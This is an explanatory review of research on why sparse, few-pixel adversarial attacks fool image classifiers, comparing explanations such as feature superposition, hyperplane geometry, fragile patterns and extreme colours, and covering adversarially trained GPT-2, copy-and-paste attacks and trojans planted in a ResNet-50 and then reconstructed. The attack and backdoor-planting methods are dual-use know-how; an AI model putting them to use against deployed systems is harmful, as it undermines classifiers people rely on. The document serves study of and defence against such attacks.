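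Much of the 0.89 correlation arises because the attack can move h in only two dimensions, so zero is the wrong baseline. To first order, a_c is the dot product of w_c with the direction in which the attack moves h, and a successful attack has to move h at least partly along w_t − w_s. Suppose ten class vectors are evenly spaced around a circle, and the attack moves h in a random direction that meets this condition. The average correlation over all ten classes is then 2/π, or about 0.64. Leaving out s and t gives roughly 0.6 to 0.7, depending on how far apart they are. The transformer's attacks follow the predicted direction more closely than these random moves would.

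Similar reasoning explains some of the decline. A wider layer gives an attack many more useful directions in which to move h, so the baseline falls too. With ten dimensions, the mean overlap between class vectors is 0.12 in size, close to the 0.11 of ten vectors spread as far apart as possible. In that arrangement, every other class overlaps equally with s and t, so r_c is zero for all of them, leaving nothing to predict.

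The profiles also describe an attack's side effects rather than its cause. The network computes every logit from the same h, so pushing h towards "car" changes the logit of any class whose vector overlaps with that direction. The "ship" logit can rise even if the attack adds nothing ship-like to the picture, and its rise doesn't help change the prediction to "car". In the five-feature network, we could trace the attack back to an input that was evidence for neither class. For the transformer, someone would still have to show which earlier features the changed pixels activate.

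Nobody appears to have computed these profiles for sparse attacks. The latent side would need no change, but on the input side, g_c · δ is a poor estimate of the change in a logit when a pixel goes from black to white, so it would be better to measure each logit's change directly.

### Does less overlap make the network harder to attack?

Giving each class its own dimension removed the adversarial examples in the linear networks but made almost no difference in the vision transformers. After the same L∞ attack, the CIFAR-10 transformers classified 11.5% of pictures correctly with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten, although the average overlap between classes was about a fifth as large with ten. Of the pictures each network had classified correctly before the attack, the attack succeeded on 80% with two dimensions and about 85% with ten, so by this measure the network with more overlap did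 slightly better.

Stevinson and colleagues present this as evidence against a different explanation, that a narrow layer makes the network worse at everything. Accuracy on blurred or noisy pictures fell from 77.2% to 50.2% as the layer narrowed, while accuracy under attack stayed low throughout. That's a fair argument against reduced capacity, but the same numbers are a problem for their own explanation. If overlap between class vectors were the main source of vulnerability, removing most of it should have raised accuracy under attack. An attack this strong might hide a difference by breaking nearly everything, so the comparison is worth repeating with a smaller limit. Overlaps in earlier layers could also keep the network vulnerable, but the experiment doesn't measure those.

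They also looked for the effect without a narrow layer. They trained transformers with 384 dimensions on CIFAR-10 and varied the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Stronger weight decay lowers the effective dimension of the activations, which they measured as the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the variation.

| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
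| Effective dimension | 29 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Correlation between profiles | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

A wide layer can therefore behave like a narrow one. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that standard regularisation may inadvertently create vulnerabilities, but for these networks they report only the correlation, not how often attacks succeeded. At a weight decay of 0.1, which they used to train all their other image networks, the correlation is only 0.14.

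The arrangement of the overlaps also depends on training. In networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the overlaps were similar across random starting points, with "cat" close to "dog". When the researchers instead started from a transformer pretrained on millions of ImageNet pictures, accuracy was close to 100% and the pattern disappeared, leaving the classes about equally spaced in an order that changed from run to run. They think the shared pattern reflects which classes a network finds hard to tell apart. If so, what an attack reveals about class overlaps in a weak classifier may not apply to a strong one.

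### Does a better reconstruction mean less superposition?

In small networks, adversarial training seemed to reduce overlap. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* tests whether it also does so in ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, either normally or against L2 attacks of three sizes. Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs with 8, 16 or 32 active features on the outputs of the network's four main stages. With the same number of active features, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately.

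They reason that superposition makes a layer's activations harder for an SAE to reconstruct. When a layer stores more features, the SAE has more features to model, and more of them are active on each picture. The SAE also has trouble telling features apart when their directions overlap heavily. The researchers acknowledge that reconstruction error is only a proxy, but say they have no hypothesis for what else could lower it.

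Reconstruction error can fall even when superposition increases. If a layer stores five features at right angles in five dimensions and three are active, a dictionary limited to two active entries can't in general rebuild those activations exactly. If the same five features are squeezed into a plane, as in the pentagon, superposition increases, but every point in the plane lies between two neighbouring directions, so two well-chosen entries can rebuild it with no error. A robust network could be easier to reconstruct for the same reason, if its activations vary along fewer directions. In the weight-decay experiment, fewer effective dimensions went with more signs of interference.

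A better test would compare both effective dimension and SAE error between the robust and ordinary networks. It would also help to know exactly which layers the SAEs were trained on. Gorton and Lewis give stage widths of 256 to 2,048 channels, which match a ResNet-50, but the stages of a ResNet-18 have 64 to 512.

They also counted active SAE features before and after dense attacks, expecting interference to switch on extra ones. At the last stage, an average of 126 features were active on unattacked pictures and 351 after PGD. A one-step attack raised the count to only 128. The PGD result fits their prediction, but an SAE may also use more features to represent any activations that differ from its training data. Pushing the activations equally far in random directions and counting again could separate the two explanations.

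Stevinson and colleagues tested whether an attack survives an SAE by passing a large vision transformer's activations through one before letting the network continue. On successfully attacked images, this raised accuracy from zero to only 1% or 2% at an early or middle layer, and to 11% at the last layer. The SAE's features therefore carried most of the attack's effect and are a reasonable place to look for it, though this doesn't show that they are the network's own features.

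### Can adversarial training add features?

Bereska and colleagues measure how many features a layer uses, instead of how well an SAE rebuilds it. They train an SAE and compute each SAE feature's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs. The number of effective features is

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one has a share of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, F is only about 1.2, because the layer hardly uses those three. They measure superposition by dividing F by the number of neurons N, and they say a layer is in superposition when F/N exceeds 1. In small networks with known features, the SAE-based value correlated at 0.94 with the value they computed from the weights.

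They then trained networks against dense PGD attacks. Whether F rose or fell depended on how hard the task was and how much capacity the network had. If robustness required less superposition, F should always have fallen.

| Set-up | Effect of adversarial training on effective features |
|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two classes | Up to twice as many |
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, ten classes | Up to 60% fewer, especially in early layers |
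| One hidden layer with 8 neurons or filters, MNIST | Fewer, however many classes |
| One hidden layer with 512 neurons or 64 filters, MNIST | More, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | Up to 50% fewer |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, late layers | Up to four times as many |

When they cut the ResNet-18 to a quarter of its width, the increase in the late layers disappeared. They conclude that a network becomes robust by adding features if it has spare capacity and by dropping them if it doesn't. In some three-class networks, however, mild adversarial training raised the feature count and stronger training lowered it, which they can't explain.

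These results show that adversarial training doesn't always reduce the number of features. They're weaker evidence about overlap, because F doesn't measure the angles between features. The fourfold increase, for example, could have happened without any superposition. Each SAE had four times as many features as the layer had neurons, so F could never exceed 4N. Wherever F grew fourfold, it must have started at N or below, so the ordinary network had no superposition there by the paper's own definition. If F rose from 0.25N to N, the adversarially trained network had none either.

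Gorton and Lewis's ResNet-18 result doesn't necessarily conflict with this one. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so their networks may have had no spare capacity, in which case Bereska and colleagues would expect features to disappear. The two measures can also give conflicting results for the same network, since a layer could use more features and still be easier to rebuild. Running both measures on the same set of robust networks would settle that part of the dispute.

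### Does a robust language model use fewer features?

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) reports a similar comparison on GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. Elimadi continued training seven copies of the trained model on the same billion tokens (words or pieces of words), one normally and six against attacks. The attacks changed the vector (list of numbers) that represents each token by up to 5% to 10% of its usual length. These attacks are dense and change numbers inside the model, unlike attacks that swap one or two words.

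The main task was to complete a sentence such as "When Ann and Tom met, Tom gave a book to" with the right name. The standard model got 99.6% of these right and the most robust one 99.4%, so a loss of ability can't explain the differences between them.

An SAE reconstructed the robust model's activations with 2.65% less error than the standard model's. The gap is small, but larger than the variation between SAEs trained from different starting points. On the same test prompts, 1,196 distinct SAE features were active at the relevant words in the robust model, 26% fewer than the 1,612 in the standard model.

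The 26% refers to how many different features appear across the whole set of prompts, not how many are active together, because both SAEs had to use an average of 32 active features per token. It therefore doesn't establish that the robust model has less interference. Fewer features active at once would mean fewer terms in the interference sum, but the robust model may reuse the same features more often, with just as many interfering at any moment. Elimadi also didn't measure the angles between the features. The drop resembles the loss of weak features that Elimadi found in small networks, but nobody labelled GPT-2's features as weak or strong in advance.

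Elimadi also looked for the part of each model that does the task. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections between its components, and a circuit is a subset of them. To test a circuit, one keeps its connections as they are and gives all the others the values they'd have if the two names were swapped. If Y is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one, the circuit's faithfulness is

(Y_circuit − Y_swapped) / (Y_original − Y_swapped)

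A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit fully reproduces the model's preference for the right name.

| Faithfulness required | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections needed, standard model | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Connections needed, robust model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model's circuit is smaller only at 90% and above. The exact ratios are uncertain because Elimadi tested sizes that roughly double each time. At 95%, the standard model needs between 8,000 and 16,000 connections and the robust one between 1,000 and 2,000. The gap also appeared in three other robust models and in a pair trained on different text, so it probably isn't specific to one training run.

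An SAE may need fewer features to describe a model even if the model's computation is no simpler. The SAE results alone would have suggested a simpler circuit at every level. Neither the SAE results nor the circuit results show whether the model's features overlap.

### How mixed are individual neurons?

All of this work assumes that networks store features in overlapping form. Part of the original evidence for this was neurons that respond to unrelated things, including a well-known one in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In late 2026, several researchers argued that such neurons are rarer than most of the field had thought.

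In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata revisits InceptionV1, the image network behind many of the early examples. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata blames the network's architecture and says weak tools for studying the network made the problem worse. With later architectural improvements but the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neurons in a language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis.

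Other studies of language models provide similar evidence. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when the neurons will be active.

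Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. The neuron looks mixed if judged only by what activates it, but it promotes the name "John" in both cases.

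A network can be hard to read even when its individual neurons are readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

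### What would this mean for a probe that looks for mixing?

Neurons can be mixed even when features don't overlap, as the rotation example from Shi and colleagues showed, and features can still overlap when neurons are readable. In Stevinson and colleagues' vision transformers, each of the 12 blocks has 1,536 neurons, and all 18,432 write into the same 384 dimensions. The directions they write along would have to overlap even if every neuron responded to only one feature. A sparse attack could exploit that overlap without activating any mixed neurons.

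If mixing within neurons is rare, though, a probe for it will raise many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 cases involve a mixed neuron, and a probe detects nine of them but also flags 5% of the other cases. It would flag about 59 cases, and only nine of them, or 15%, would be real. A sparse attack would probably do worse, since it can succeed for many reasons unrelated to mixing.

However, Shone and Dunlap's 1% describes the cases they sampled, while an attacker searches for whatever works, which could include combinations that ordinary inputs almost never produce. The inputs that activate a neuron also matter as much as the concept it adds. If a few words about the Gospels activate the "John" neuron in a text about something else, they could push the model towards "John" there too, even though the neuron only ever adds one concept.

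Readable neurons would also make such a probe easier to check. After changing five pixels, one could list the neurons whose activity changed most and see what each one does, without first training an SAE. If neurons for green skin and ponds caused the label to change from "dog" to "frog", the network would seem to be responding to ordinary evidence for a frog. Interference would be a more plausible explanation if the neurons responsible were for car wheels.

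## What else could explain why a few pixels suffice?

A few pixels could change a decision even in a network with no overlapping features. The cause might instead be the geometry of the input space, fragile patterns in the training data, the extreme colours that sparse attacks use, or how convolutional layers spread a small change. We would expect the pixels an attack changes to differ between these explanations.

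### A space cut by hyperplanes

Shamir and colleagues start with a space of n inputs cut into regions by m hyperplanes (flat boundaries). Each hyperplane gives a number whose sign shows which side of it a picture is on, so a list of m signs identifies the picture's region. Each column of a matrix M lists how much these m numbers change when one input rises by 1. According to Theorem 1, if a combination of at most k columns of M has the same signs as a region, then changing at most k inputs is enough to move from any point in another region to some point in that one.

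Suppose there are two hyperplanes, and the signs of two numbers show which side of each the picture is on. The signs are (+, −), and the attacker wants (−, +). Raising input 1 by 1 changes the numbers by (3, 2), and raising input 2 by 1 changes them by (1, 4). Changing one input alone isn't sure to work, because it moves both numbers in the same direction. But lowering input 1 by 1 and raising input 2 by 1 changes them by (−2, 2), and a large enough multiple of this change always reaches the target region.

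More inputs offer more combinations. If the signs in M are random, Shamir and colleagues estimate that k changes are usually enough once n exceeds about

2^(m/k) / m^((k−1)/k)

Twenty hyperplanes can create over a million regions. Moving between them by changing one input requires a network with about a million inputs, but changing two requires only about 250. The estimate of 250 is optimistic because it treats different choices of columns as independent. With 250 inputs, pairs of columns covered about 35% of the possible sign patterns, half of what independence would give, though coverage rises quickly with the number of inputs.

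A deep ReLU network is linear within small regions, so Shamir and colleagues extend the idea to a network with m classes:

1. Draw a straight line from the picture to any picture of the target class, and record the network's m outputs along it.
2. Choose m inputs of the original picture and freeze the rest.
3. Find the change to those m inputs that moves the outputs along the recorded path. This requires an invertible m-by-m matrix.
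4. Take a step, recompute the matrix whenever a ReLU switches on or off, and continue until the outputs match the target picture's.

The L0 count stays at m because every step changes the same inputs. One extra input helps the search get past ReLU boundaries where it would otherwise get stuck, so the predicted number is m + 1. On MNIST, which has ten classes, the search failed with 10 pixels and succeeded with 11.

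Despite the impressive match, the number of classes is a poor guide to the size of a minimal support, because the attack did something much harder than change the decision. When it turned a 7 into a 3, it reproduced all ten of the target picture's logits. Changing the decision only requires one wrong logit to exceed the correct one, and in a linear network with unlimited input values, changing a single input can usually do that. For ImageNet, the number of classes would suggest 1,001 inputs, but σ-zero needed a median of 5 colour values on one network.

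The argument also implies that the attacker can choose almost any m + 1 inputs, but Shamir and colleagues tested only one set, the 11 pixels that varied most across the training pictures. They conclude that adversarial training should not affect whether such examples exist. But the sTRADES network, trained against sparse attacks, still classified most CIFAR-10 pictures correctly after GRS changed 20 pixels. GRS may have missed some attacks, but the limit on pixel values, which the argument leaves out, probably protects many of these pictures.

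A classifier can resist few-pixel attacks even when a changed pixel can take any value. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for such a classifier to exist. Its theory builds on the idea that natural data are concentrated in small parts of the input space. The theory led to Box-NN, a simple classifier that improved on the previous best robustness guarantees for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

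Suppose one class contains only black pictures and the other only white ones, each with 784 pixels. A classifier that counts each pixel as dark or light and takes a majority vote stays correct after any change to up to 391 pixels. One that averages brightness can be fooled by changing one pixel if pixel values are unlimited. The data and the input space are the same in both cases, so the difference in vulnerability comes from the classifier.

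### Patterns that are useful but fragile

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that attacks exploit patterns that really do help to classify ordinary pictures. By "feature" they mean any number f(x) computed from a picture, not a direction in a layer, so we'll call it a pattern here. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a pattern is useful if

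E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over ordinary pictures. It is robustly useful if

E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful pattern is fragile if an attacker can reverse its link with the correct class. A faint texture that is slightly more common in cat pictures might be one example.

To test whether attacks use such patterns, they made small dense perturbations that moved training pictures towards other classes, and relabelled each picture with its target class, so the labels look wrong to a person. They then trained new networks on these pictures alone and tested them on ordinary pictures with the correct labels. The table gives the percentage classified correctly.

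| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Attacked, random target class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Attacked, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Some of the accuracy with random targets may come from robust patterns. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, attributes at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points to faint traces of these patterns in the perturbations. Using fixed targets largely avoids this problem. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns from the visible dog will get ordinary pictures wrong, so the useful information has to come from the perturbations.

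In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis suggest instead that training on attacks works because they "encode interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". They don't explain how a new network would learn the right classes from these combinations, but the five-feature pentagon suggests one way. In an attack from class 1 to class 2, input 3 has a coefficient of 1.118 and input 2 only 0.691, so a new network might wrongly learn that input 3 means class 2. But much of this interference cancels out when the coefficients are averaged over all four starting classes. The averages are 1.25 for input 2, 0.39 for inputs 1 and 3, and −1.01 for inputs 4 and 5, which makes input 2 the best sign of class 2.

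That could explain why random targets work. Fixed targets don't allow this averaging, and accuracy is lower with them. But Ilyas and colleagues would also expect lower accuracy, because the visible content then points to the wrong class, so we can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) shows that the result depends on the attack. Nakkiran designed dense attacks that would fool one network while ten others still gave the correct answer. Under an L∞ limit, these attacks fooled the first network 98.6% of the time. They fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD attacks. A network trained on the relabelled pictures classified 2.5% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 23.7% when the pictures were made with PGD. The network with 2.5% accuracy had mostly learned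 to recognise the original object and give it the wrong label.

These attacks may exploit accidental interference, but overfitting could also make them possible. In another experiment, Nakkiran trained a network to tell almost uniformly black pictures from almost uniformly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, shifting each pixel's value by 0.01 changed almost every decision after the network had fitted nearly all the labels. A simple linear classifier could withstand shifts of 0.9.

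All of these experiments used dense attacks. Ordinary sparse attacks usually transfer poorly, so they resemble Nakkiran's attacks more than PGD. Repeating the relabelling experiment with sparse attacks would be a better test. If a new network learned the right classes, the changed pixels would have to contain patterns useful beyond the attacked network. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the new network might ignore the changed pixels and learn from the original object.

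### Do extreme colours break the network?

A sparse attack can put a white pixel in the middle of dark fur, a contrast that ordinary photographs rarely contain. Suppose a first-layer filter subtracts the average of a pixel's eight neighbours from the pixel itself. In a smooth area the result might be 0.02, but for a white pixel surrounded by black it is 1, or 50 times as large. Training may never have produced such a response, so later layers could process it incorrectly even if no features overlap. We would then expect attacks to mostly change pixels where black or white stands out most, whether or not those pixels are on the object.

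Extreme values make sparse attacks stronger. In experiments by Modas and colleagues, one attack failed on most pictures when its pixels were clipped to the valid range. But extreme values aren't enough on their own, because the control that gave them to random pixels usually failed too. One could measure how much they contribute by restricting the attack to colours already found near each pixel and counting how many more pixels it needs.

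Defences that discard unusual values, such as median filters, may also help explain why a few pixels suffice. A 3 by 3 median filter completely removes an isolated white pixel on a black background. The network's output then no longer depends on that pixel, so the matrix in Shamir and colleagues' argument can't be inverted. They suggest instead that median filters might help because these filters are usually discontinuous, but a median is continuous and piecewise linear, so discontinuity can't be the reason.

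*Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2024) studies classifiers based on a similar idea. They drop the largest and smallest terms from a weighted sum before adding the rest. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) argues that defending against L0 attacks requires rethinking both architectures and training methods. Its defence performed well on MNIST and CIFAR, while adversarial training alone failed. The later success of sTRADES suggests that adversarial training can help after all if the attacks used in training are good enough.

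### How far does one changed pixel spread?

In a convolutional network, a single pixel can affect a wide area of later layers. With 3 by 3 filters, it can affect a 3 by 3 area after one layer, 5 by 5 after two and 33 by 33 after sixteen, which is enough to cover a CIFAR-10 picture. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* measures this spread with propagation maps, which show the largest difference across a layer's channels, at each position, between activations before and after the attack. In one successful attack on a ResNet, the changed pixel strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's map.

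However, failed attacks can spread just as strongly as successful ones. In one such failure, the network's confidence in the correct class fell only from 100% to 99%. Across 1,000 attempts, of which 318 succeeded, the average size of the change in each layer didn't distinguish successes from failures. An attack may need to spread widely to succeed, but its success must also depend on which activations change and in what direction. Interference and fragile patterns could both explain this dependence.

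Vargas and Su, who ran these experiments, also applied the colour change from each successful attack to a different pixel of the same picture.

| Where they applied the change | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| A random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| A neighbouring pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |

They conclude that the vulnerability lies in receptive fields, the small areas that a filter covers, rather than in single pixels. This makes sense because moving a pixel by one position moves the filters' responses by the same amount, and later layers often combine nearby responses. Still, about two thirds of moves to a neighbouring pixel broke the attack, so the exact pixel matters too.

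### Which evidence would tell the explanations apart?

| Explanation | Which pixels should an attack choose? | What would count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | Pixels that activate features overlapping with the classes involved | Removing the overlap doesn't make the attack harder |
| Hyperplane geometry | Almost any set of sufficient size | Random sets usually fail, even with the best colours |
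| Useful but fragile patterns | Pixels with faint evidence for the new class, often shared between networks | New networks learn nothing useful from the changed pixels |
| Extreme colours | Pixels where black or white stands out most | Colours from the surrounding area work just as well |
| Spread through convolutions | Pixels in vulnerable areas, where neighbours also work | Neighbouring pixels work no more often than distant ones |

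A white pixel on a dog's ear would be consistent with every explanation. It might activate a feature that overlaps with "cat", carry a faint pattern found in cat pictures, stand out against dark fur or lie in a sensitive receptive field. If almost any location would work, the pixel might also be there by chance. Neither the small number of pixels needed nor the existence of many different decisive sets favours any of these explanations.

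Changing randomly chosen pixels usually fails to fool the network, which counts against the geometric argument, at least within the valid range of pixel values. However, the controls didn't search for the best colours at each new location. The perturbations also transfer poorly between networks, which counts against explanations based on patterns that all networks share. Poor transfer is compatible with interference, which can differ between networks, and we'd also expect it if each network had overfitted in its own way.

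The most useful experiments would change one possible cause at a time. For example, one could train two networks that differ only in the width of one layer, then attack each with and without extreme colours. If banning extreme colours raised the number of pixels needed equally in both networks, and widening the layer made no difference, overlap in that layer would be an unlikely cause.

### Several causes at once

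Supporters of the superposition explanation don't claim it accounts for every attack. Stevinson and colleagues write that attacks find whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation, and that superposition may dominate when capacity is limited but be secondary elsewhere. Gorton and Lewis go further. They think superposition might be the primary cause and could in theory explain every adversarial phenomenon they know of. But they accept that their experiments are consistent with several causes, and that they can't measure how much superposition contributes in real networks.

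*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) makes similar concessions for the other side. It says the team that ran the relabelling experiment never meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs, or that they come purely from the dataset. Perhaps only some architectures can learn the fragile patterns. But the data do play a part. When the team rebuilt the training pictures to contain mainly what a robust network uses, ordinary training produced much more robust networks.

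These causes can also work together in a single attack. An extreme colour might produce an unusually large response in the first layer. Convolutions could then spread that response until it activates a feature for car wheels. If that feature overlaps with "cat", the decision might change. Blocking any one of these steps could stop the attack, so none of them alone would explain its success.

Which weakness requires the smallest perturbation also depends on how we measure size. The L0 count is the same however extreme the colours of the changed pixels are, so extreme colours could explain most sparse attacks on a network even if interference explained most of the dense ones.

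## Has such an attack led to a confirmed finding about a network?

Attacks that can change a large patch of a picture have led to confirmed findings. Researchers have studied such patches, guessed which real objects would confuse a network, and confirmed some of the guesses by pasting photographs of those objects into other pictures. For attacks that change only a few pixels, the closest thing to a confirmed finding is that researchers have recovered flaws they had planted themselves.

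Researchers can think of a plausible explanation for almost any perturbation. Zhu and colleagues, for example, suggested that a network associated killer whales with their trainers. A guess like that needs to be confirmed by a test that doesn't rely on the same perturbation.

### From a strange patch to a traffic light

Casper, Nadeau and Kreiman (2021) wanted attacks that people could describe in words. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, they make patches by adjusting the activations inside an image generator (a network that produces pictures) rather than adjusting pixels directly. The patches tend to contain recognisable shapes and textures. Casper et al. optimise each patch over many pictures and under random blurring, rotation and colour changes, so it can't depend on the details of one picture.

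These patches can be much more effective than real objects. When the researchers shrank real pictures of the target class and pasted them into other pictures, the network's average confidence in that class was 0.24%. They also printed the ten best of 100 synthetic patches and photographed each next to nine objects. The network's average confidence in the target class was 31% in those photographs, though it varied widely.

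A patch that seems to show colourful balls might work because of the balls, or because of a fine pattern that nobody notices. Casper, Nadeau and Kreiman tested this with copy-and-paste attacks:

1. Choose two classes, such as "bee" and "fly", and make patches that turn pictures of the first into the second.
2. Look through the patches for anything that resembles a real object.
3. Paste photographs of that object into ordinary pictures of the first class.
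4. Check whether the network now chooses the second class.

Some patches for bees and flies looked like traffic lights. When the researchers pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee, the network could mistake the bee for a fly. Blue objects similarly made it mistake Indian elephants for African ones. The traffic light result supports the guess because few people would have thought to try a traffic light, and the photograph doesn't contain the synthetic patch's fine pattern.

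It's harder to say how often the guesses work. For each attack, Casper, Nadeau and Kreiman show the six pictures out of 50 on which confidence in the target class rose most, and for most attacks they tried up to ten photographs of objects. If any random object made the network classify 5% of bee pictures as flies, a single photograph would succeed on six or more of 50 pictures only about 4% of the time, but at least one of ten photographs would do so about a third of the time. Casper, Nadeau and Kreiman also tried to make the network classify traffic lights as flies, but Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) later noted in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that those examples didn't succeed.

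The patches revealed a link between traffic lights and the network's "fly" output that a simpler method missed. When the researchers generated images that maximise this output, they found little sign of traffic lights in them. Such images show what the network associates with flies in general, while the patches show what would make it classify a bee as a fly.

### Guesses that came from inside the network

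Other copy-and-paste tests began with the network's activations instead of an attack. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped the combinations of neurons that commonly fire together. The maps helped them explain why adding a baseball to an image can switch a network's decision from "grey whale" to "great white shark".

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described individual neurons by combining simple concepts. When a description suggested that a neuron responded to unrelated things or relied on a misleading correlation, they could use the description to build a copy-and-paste example by hand. Some examples built for a ResNet-18 also fooled three other networks trained on the same scene dataset. A mistake shared by four different architectures probably comes partly from their training data, so it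 is weak evidence of accidental interference in any one of them.

### What happens at scale?

Casper and colleagues automated the guessing with a method called SNAFUE. For each pair of original and target classes, it makes ten synthetic patches and compares the activations they cause near the end of the network with those of 265,457 natural images. It takes the 300 closest matches, leaving out any that the network already links to the target class. It then pastes each of these natural images into 50 pictures of the original class and keeps the ten natural images that most raise the network's confidence in the target class.

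Casper and colleagues knew of nine earlier copy-and-paste attacks that had succeeded on ImageNet networks, and SNAFUE found working natural patches for all nine. In most cases, the patches resembled the objects people had found by hand. The researchers then paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes the network most confused it with, and obtained 50,000 natural patches from these pairs.

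| Patches | Share that worked at least half the time |
|---|---|
| Natural images chosen by SNAFUE | 6.9% |
| Pieces of target-class pictures, with the same screening | 10.4% |

A natural image that the network doesn't associate with the target class on its own can therefore work about two thirds as often as a piece of the target class. A useful comparison would be 300 randomly chosen images put through the same screening, because picking the best ten of 300 will improve almost any set of candidates.

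The attacks mostly failed when the two classes were very different. Only one of 1,000 natural patches made the network label pictures of clothing as traffic-related objects at least half the time, even though each patch covered about 15% of the picture.

Some of the mistakes seem to come from the training data. Cats made the network label envelopes as cartons, and children made it label two-seat bicycles as tricycles. Casper and colleagues think others come from how the network represents things. For example, black-and-white birds pushed its decisions towards "killer whale".

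The killer whale example is the most relevant to the question of shared representations, but it doesn't settle the question. The network might store "black and white" as a single feature, at right angles to its other features, and use it as ordinary evidence for killer whales. Birds would then cause the same mistake without any interference between features. Copy-and-paste tests can confirm that an object affects a decision, but not how the network stores the object.

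### Can attacks find flaws that researchers planted?

Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary network's flaws to check guesses against. Casper and colleagues therefore planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50, each of which made the network favour a chosen class when a particular trigger appeared. They relabelled a small share of training pictures that contained the triggers, then continued training on the altered set. With one trojan, adding a smiley emoji to any picture led the network to classify it as "bullfrog". With another, the network could classify pictures that naturally contained a fork as "cicada".

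They then used nine methods to reconstruct the triggers without any pictures that contained them. For each method, 100 people looked at the reconstructions and tried to pick the true trigger from eight options. The best methods, which included the feature-level patches and SNAFUE, averaged less than 50% correct, compared with 12.5% for guessing. None worked reliably when the trigger was a visual style, such as jaguar fur spread over the whole picture.

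One of the nine, TABOR, is the most like a sparse attack because it penalises the size of the reconstructed trigger. Guo and colleagues developed it in 2019 and used it to recover planted triggers of only a few pixels, a result that Casper and colleagues reproduced. This is the nearest case to a confirmed finding from a sparse attack, since the search identified particular pixels and the researchers knew what the planted trigger was. However, TABOR was among the worst methods on the larger triggers. The patch triggers covered about 8% of the image, and a search that favours small changes may find something else instead.

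Recovering a trojan also reveals little about overlapping features. The network learned in training to treat the trigger as evidence for the target class, so the attack found an association it had learned directly. Trojans are probably also easier to find than natural flaws. The patch triggers worked on 92% to 98% of pictures.

Attribution methods did poorly even when the trigger was in the picture. Casper and colleagues tested 16 of them on pictures with patch triggers and measured how well each method's map matched the patch's true position. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the picture and records how the output changes, consistently beat an edge detector that doesn't use the network.

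### Small edits to text

Similar tests exist for text. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) use a language model to rewrite parts of a text until a classifier changes its decision. The edits aren't very sparse, averaging 17% of the text's words for film reviews and about a third for reading-comprehension passages. Ross and colleagues also acknowledge that part of an edit might have been enough to change the decision.

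In one film review, an edit changed a rating from 7/10 to 4/10 and left the text overwhelmingly positive, but the classifier's label switched to "negative". Ross and colleagues suspected that the classifier relied heavily on ratings. They examined 902 of the smallest edits and found that ratings changed more often than their frequency in the reviews would predict. This supports their suspicion, but the evidence comes from the same method that prompted it. Changing only the ratings in new reviews would be an independent test.

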